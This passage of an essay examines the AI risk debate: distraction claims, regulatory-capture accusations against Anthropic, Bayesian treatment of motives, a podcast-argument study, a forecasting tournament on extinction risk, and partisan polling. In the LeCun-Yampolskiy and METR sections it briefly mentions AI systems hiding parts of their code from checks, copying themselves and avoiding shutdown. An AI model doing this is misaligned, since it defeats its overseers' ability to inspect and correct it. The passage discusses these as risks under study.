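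The paper's title makes a stronger claim than these results support. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Testing a few headlines also cannot show the effect of years of coverage. The more serious part of the charge was always that the warnings affect funding, regulators' attention, or whose expertise counts, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding leaves those questions open.

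The evidence on whether warnings about extinction drew institutions' attention and money away from AI's present harms is patchy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of publicity about extinction, still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. That August the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, $1.33 million, more than twice its previous grant. But three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November were about catastrophic dangers. Nobody knows how much attention or money present harms would have received without the warnings.

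Safety writers were pleased with the experiments. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, calls the finding "rather definitive". Its author disliked Hoes's phrase "sci-fi doom" but reasonably argued that someone who used it was unlikely to have slanted the result in the safety camp's favour. Only the first experiment gave good evidence that warnings of extinction increase concern about present harms, so the post is wrong to say that they clearly seem to.

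The post then makes the opposite accusation, that ethics concerns are "poisoning the well" for concerns about extinction, because the word "safety" had become toxic in the Trump administration. Its author had just advised readers to assume that claims of this kind are generally false, but cites no study for this one. A commenter pointed out that the experiments had not tested whether concern about present harms reduces concern about extinction. This is only one blog post, but its author seems to have asked for less evidence when the claim suited the safety camp.

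The same post quotes a concession from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for his criticism of AI hype. He wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, which suited his own side, and that he had changed his mind more than a year before the paper came out. He had also come to doubt that the safety camp was crowding the ethics camp out of policy, since he thought the two had often benefited from each other's efforts, beginning with Biden's order.

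### Do warnings serve the companies that give them?

Accelerationists often accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. They say the companies warn of catastrophe to obtain rules that will protect them from competitors. David Sacks, a White House adviser, made this accusation about the plan that Amodei published in November 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the plan includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build the next. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block the training or release of a model.

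Sacks is not a pure accelerationist. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he thinks the companies should slow down without asking for anything in return, and that they should be disciplined through liability for faulty products rather than a system of official approval. Some critics in the ethics camp make the same charge as his side. According to Bristow and colleagues, these critics say that talk of extinction makes a company's product sound powerful and encourages red tape that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

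The motive is plausible. Lowe Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at its extraordinary rate, the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly". Whether the plan would protect that position depends on its details. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 0.05 per cent of annual revenue from a company with $10 billion, but 10 per cent from one with $50 million. This would be good evidence for the charge if the law covered small companies, but much weaker evidence if it covered only those training the most powerful models. The effect of the waiting period is harder to predict. It would hurt the leading company most, because others could use the time to catch up, but if all the leading companies had to wait, it might preserve their order.

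Conduct is also evidence. A company that really fears what it is building should accept some disadvantage without a law requiring it, and Sacks's demand is a reasonable test of that. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says Anthropic already observes a 14-day version of the wait. This counts slightly in Amodei's favour, though 14 days is a small part of the delay he wants to impose on everyone. He might reply in good faith that a company that slows down alone will lose its place to a less careful one. Amodei also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed, so the company's interests cannot explain why he first took up the subject, though they could still have shaped this plan.

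If the companies are trying to capture the government, they have had little success. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the president and Congress were in no hurry to act, and Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reported that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. This is evidence against capture having already happened, but someone may still be attempting it.

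Sacks also suggested that Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off new calls for reform, had resigned as part of something "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. Messages arranging the resignation would be evidence for this. Without them, the suggestion makes the theory that AI panic is a political ploy very hard to disprove. If both a company's warnings and a resignation from the company are part of the ploy, it is unclear what an insider could do that would count as sincere.

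### Why motive does not settle the matter

Suppose Sacks is right about Amodei's motives, and a reader puts the chance of serious danger at 20 per cent. The reader thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that Amodei would call for rules if the danger were real, and the same chance if it were not, since the rules would help his company either way. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the reader should ignore the warning and stay at 20 per cent. Going down to 5 per cent would be a mistake, because a self-interested warning is no evidence that the danger is absent. The motive also affects only how far to trust Amodei's word. If he offers an argument, or a test that outsiders can repeat, they can check it whatever he stands to gain. Sacks suggested in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fears are overblown and "becoming a panic". He may be right, but he needs reasons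 other than Anthropic's financial interests to show it.

Critics in the ethics camp make a similar mistake when they reject the safety camp's worries because of where the ideas came from. Some trace those ideas to eugenics. Bristow and colleagues reply that good and bad ideas can be mixed together, and that critics should identify which parts of the safety camp's work depend on the bad ones. The difficulty of controlling a system more capable than its makers does not obviously depend on any of the bad ideas.

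The safety camp has its own version, in which sceptics deny that AI is progressing because admitting it would damage their interests or standing. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention people who dismiss ethics research as the work of "AI capability deniers", but name none of them. The nearest named example is a 2023 essay by the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whose title calls the distraction argument "a thinly-disguised fight over group status/politics". Byrnes attributes an opponent's argument to group loyalty, but that argument is about distraction, not whether AI is progressing.

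Financial interest probably doesn't explain most such denial, because the people with the most money in AI gain from talk of rapid progress. Identity is a more plausible explanation, especially for someone who has built a reputation on calling AI hype. One could check this by finding sceptics who cited a test while AI models were failing it, and seeing whether they called it meaningless once the models passed. The safety camp should face the same check, since some of its members may trust a test only when the result is alarming.

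Bristow and colleagues report that safety researchers resented hearing language models dismissed as "spicy autocorrect". If that was a prediction that the models would never do much more than complete sentences, it was badly wrong. By late 2026, Amodei and Sacks were arguing over rules for models that help to build their successors. But the error doesn't show that sceptics were protecting their reputations, because someone who weighed the evidence honestly could also have expected progress to stall.

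## Whether disagreement about AI comes from loyalty or from forecasts

People who weigh the evidence honestly can still expect different things from AI. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the points where opposing arguments about AI diverge. They used almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview series that began in 2018 and often features AI researchers and executives.

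Two language models separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, both stated and unstated. A third model reconciled the two versions. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and value judgements. The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk, the danger that AI will destroy humanity, with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The models judged that nobody could consistently hold both conclusions in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. They searched those pairs for incompatible premises and picked out the root disagreements, the ones that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

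In the average pair, causal claims made up 40.1 per cent of the root disagreements, forecasts 25.7 per cent, current facts 19.0 per cent and values 11.1 per cent. Current facts made up 38.6 per cent of the premises, about twice their share of the disagreements, while forecasts' share of the disagreements was more than twice their share of the premises. This is partly because speakers often mention facts that nobody disputes, such as the impossibility of a perpetual motion machine. Even so, the guests seem to disagree mainly about what AI will do and why.

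### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One of the pairs sets Yann LeCun against Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control a superintelligent system. They gave their arguments in separate interviews.

LeCun expects AI to improve gradually. He thinks engineers will build a system as smart as a cat before anything smarter, and will add safeguards at each stage, much as they made jet engines safer by refining them over decades. He also expects many groups to have powerful AI, so people can use good systems against any that go rogue. He says new technologies have always led to countermeasures.

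Yampolskiy expects AI systems to keep learning and eventually rewrite themselves. Guaranteeing their safety would then mean writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. A system that can change itself could also store parts of its code where nobody would check them. People could not recover from extinction as they can from an ordinary security failure.

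In Koçak and colleagues' models, LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree on seven points. The three root disagreements are whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a disaster recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to a danger that allows no second chance. The other four, including whether engineers can build in reliable obedience, depend on the first.

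This breakdown of the argument is useful, but its labels are debatable. The models classed the disagreement about countermeasures as one of current fact, but it is about whether a past pattern will continue. The breakdown may also omit a difference in values. LeCun concludes that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. Both conclusions could be true, just as an engineer could consider a bridge's risks manageable without guaranteeing that it will never fail. Koçak and colleagues note that both men consider extinction unacceptable, but the two men may still differ over how much risk of it people should accept.

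The method also misses disputes about facts that only one speaker mentions. LeCun says language models give little more help with making biological weapons than a search engine does. Many people who worry about such weapons would deny this, but Yampolskiy's argument doesn't mention biological weapons, so the method doesn't count LeCun's claim as a disagreement. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they compared the arguments with summaries written by language models and did not check the later matching of one speaker against another.

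The models did find disputes about values in other debates. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, argued that chatbots can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her results, but he thought human company was better in itself. This suggests that the low figure for values on existential risk is not just a result of the method missing such disputes, though guests on a technology podcast may be unusually inclined to argue about mechanisms.

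A more serious limit is that the reasons people give may not be the ones that convinced them. Koçak and colleagues say that they do not explain why speakers hold their views. Someone defending their side would also offer forecasts and causal claims, since an open appeal to loyalty would persuade nobody. Daniel Williams's press-secretary theory predicts much the same pattern, in which people agree on clear facts and disagree about what they mean. Forecasts about superintelligence also leave much room for bias, since nobody can check them yet. The podcast study therefore cannot distinguish honest forecasters from skilful advocates. It does count against a cruder form of tribalism in which each side has its own facts, as in Limbaugh's two universes.

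### Eight weeks of argument

A better way to test whether disagreement comes from loyalty is to bring opponents together and see what changes their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023, and a version of the study appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025 as "Belief updating in AI-risk debates". The eleven "concerned" participants were all experts in relevant fields. Most of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

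The participants read background material, argued online and by video, and estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy tiny, for at least a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

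At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance at 25 per cent and the median sceptic at 0.10 per cent. Eight weeks later the figures were 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent. The debate explained little of even this small change, as many participants said something else had changed their minds. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of the language model GPT-4.

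The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for their disagreement. They also agreed on more than the headline figures suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work. For a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery, the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance and the concerned group 40 per cent. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, and the sceptics by about 2450.

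The participants also looked for the questions whose answers would most change their estimates, mostly ones due to be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if it had, because they wanted demonstrations rather than theory, and the concerned group would worry less if years of progress had passed without the danger appearing. The institute calculated that the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

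That average can hide large changes. The institute describes a sceptic who puts the risk at 1 per cent and thinks a warning sign has a 20 per cent chance of appearing. The sceptic would raise the estimate to 3.37 per cent if the sign appeared and lower it to 0.41 per cent if it didn't. Even after more than tripling, the estimate would still be far below 20 per cent.

The groups also mostly wanted to know different things. The most informative questions for the concerned group were about research on making AI follow human intentions, while those for the sceptics were about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Neither group would have learned much from near-term economic effects, although people often argue about them in public.

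### Why so few people moved

Under Bayes' rule, people who start far apart can stay far apart without any bias. Suppose both groups see evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The concerned participant at 20 per cent should move to about 43 per cent, and the sceptic at 0.12 per cent to about 0.36 per cent. The gap between them has roughly doubled, although both gave the evidence the same weight. Moving the sceptic to 20 per cent would take evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe were coming as if it weren't.

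The sceptics based their prior on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group based theirs on the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. Both are reasonable starting points, and the groups could not establish in eight weeks of discussion which one fits AI better.

The evidence was probably also weak. Participants who already knew the main arguments would have learned little from hearing them again, and the institute had deliberately recruited people who disagreed strongly. But the disagreement itself should have moved them. If a sceptic thinks the experts on the other side are just as capable and well informed, those experts' estimate of 20 per cent is a reason to doubt the sceptic's own 0.12 per cent, and the same holds in reverse. Neither group moved far, which suggests that each thought the other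 was worse at this kind of question, whether for good reasons or out of pride.

There are some signs that social ties matter. The concerned participants came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. People in such a network may risk losing friends and jobs if they change their minds. The sceptics also had an identity to protect if they prided themselves on not falling for dramatic stories. Both groups said that learning whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030 would tell them a great deal. The institute thinks this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind would point to new evidence, rather than because people want to fit in. The study could not separate this trust-based explanation from conformity.

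The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted. This difference offers a way to test for loyalty. If it reflects a view about method, the sceptics should be just as wary of a long argument that AI will be safe, such as LeCun's, which has several steps. The concerned participants should also find many-step arguments persuasive in debates where they have no side. The institute has proposed studying whether the difference appears in other debates.

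Participants also estimated in advance how much particular events would change their minds, which allows another test, though most of the questions resolve in 2030. If a participant expected to become much more worried if METR found dangerous abilities, but then dismissed such a finding, that would fit the loyalty explanation. It would not fit if participants changed their minds by about as much as they had estimated, even if the changes were small.

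### Whether Americans are sorting by party

Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes about forecasts could become disputes about identity. One sign of this among the American public would be opinions on AI correlating with party affiliation.

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a June 2025 Pew Research Center finding that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Since 2023, the Republican figure had fallen by 9 points and the Democratic figure had risen by 5, so the two may have matched only briefly as they moved in opposite directions.

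The national average does not show this movement. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 52 per cent of all Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in both 2023 and 2026. In April 2026, Fox News found that 53 per cent of Republican voters had a favourable opinion of AI, while 61 per cent of Democrats had an unfavourable one. Fox News asked a different question from Pew, but this is the kind of gap one would expect if the parties had kept moving.

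Views of the government have changed more clearly. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024, under President Biden, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Trump in office, the figures were 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats. The change of president seems to explain this reversal better than anything about the technology itself. That does not necessarily make the reversal tribal, because Democrats had ordinary reasons to expect less from agencies run by people whose aims they did not share.

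The parties are closer on regulation itself. In a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that majorities in both parties, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some of the 24-point gap may come from the wording, since a Republican who answers "too little" is also criticising a Republican administration.

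The gap between the parties is usually smaller when poll questions don't mention the government's record. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 83 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans said AI rules should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports that in a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 76 per cent of Democrats and 64 per cent of Republicans favoured a formal government review of the most advanced models before release.

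Republicans and Democrats have diverged faster in their opinions of the companies. In the annual Axios Harris poll, OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in May 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened, but Anthropic's was only 1 point. People may judge Anthropic without thinking about party, or two partisan reactions may have cancelled out. Republicans had generally warmed to AI companies, but Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons.

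People can disagree about AI companies and still agree about rules, because someone who trusts a bank can still want inspectors to check its books. Companies also give partisans more to react to, because their famous executives praise or quarrel with a president, while survey questions about "regulation" usually don't mention a politician. Annenberg's researchers suggest that AI is too new an issue to have settled party lines.

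Their own survey shows how naming politicians can widen the partisan gap. It asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better than he has, and 73 per cent of Democrats said yes, compared with 8 per cent of Republicans. This 65-point gap was the smallest on any of the eight issues in the survey, but far larger than the gap on whether the government has done enough. Most Democrats would probably prefer Harris on any subject, so the answers are weak evidence of what people think the rules should be.

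*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians in which beliefs about AI's economic effects correlated with political preferences. Dolan says that voters tend to adopt the views of their chosen leaders. A survey taken at one time cannot show this, because people may also choose leaders who already share their views.

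Republicans have not simply followed Trump on the pace of AI. He has opposed slowing it down, yet *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes bipartisan concern about its speed in an AP-NORC poll published in October. In that poll, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8 per cent too slowly. Few thought that either party had an advantage on the issue, although Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* had found a significant Democratic lead among voters a few weeks earlier. If people accepted whatever their leaders endorsed, Republicans ought to be much less worried about speed than they are. But they may not know Trump's position, or may not yet think of it as their party's.

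An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would describe the same policy, such as a safety review before a model's release, to three randomly chosen groups. They would tell one group that Trump supported it, another that leading Democrats did, and the third nothing about who supported it. A difference in support between the groups would show that endorsements matter, but not whether loyalty or trust was the reason. The researchers could also show everyone the same evidence that such reviews fail to catch dangerous models, and ask how good that evidence is. If Republicans rated it worse when Trump backed the policy, and Democrats rated it worse when their own leaders did, that would be much closer to the tribal epistemology Roberts described.
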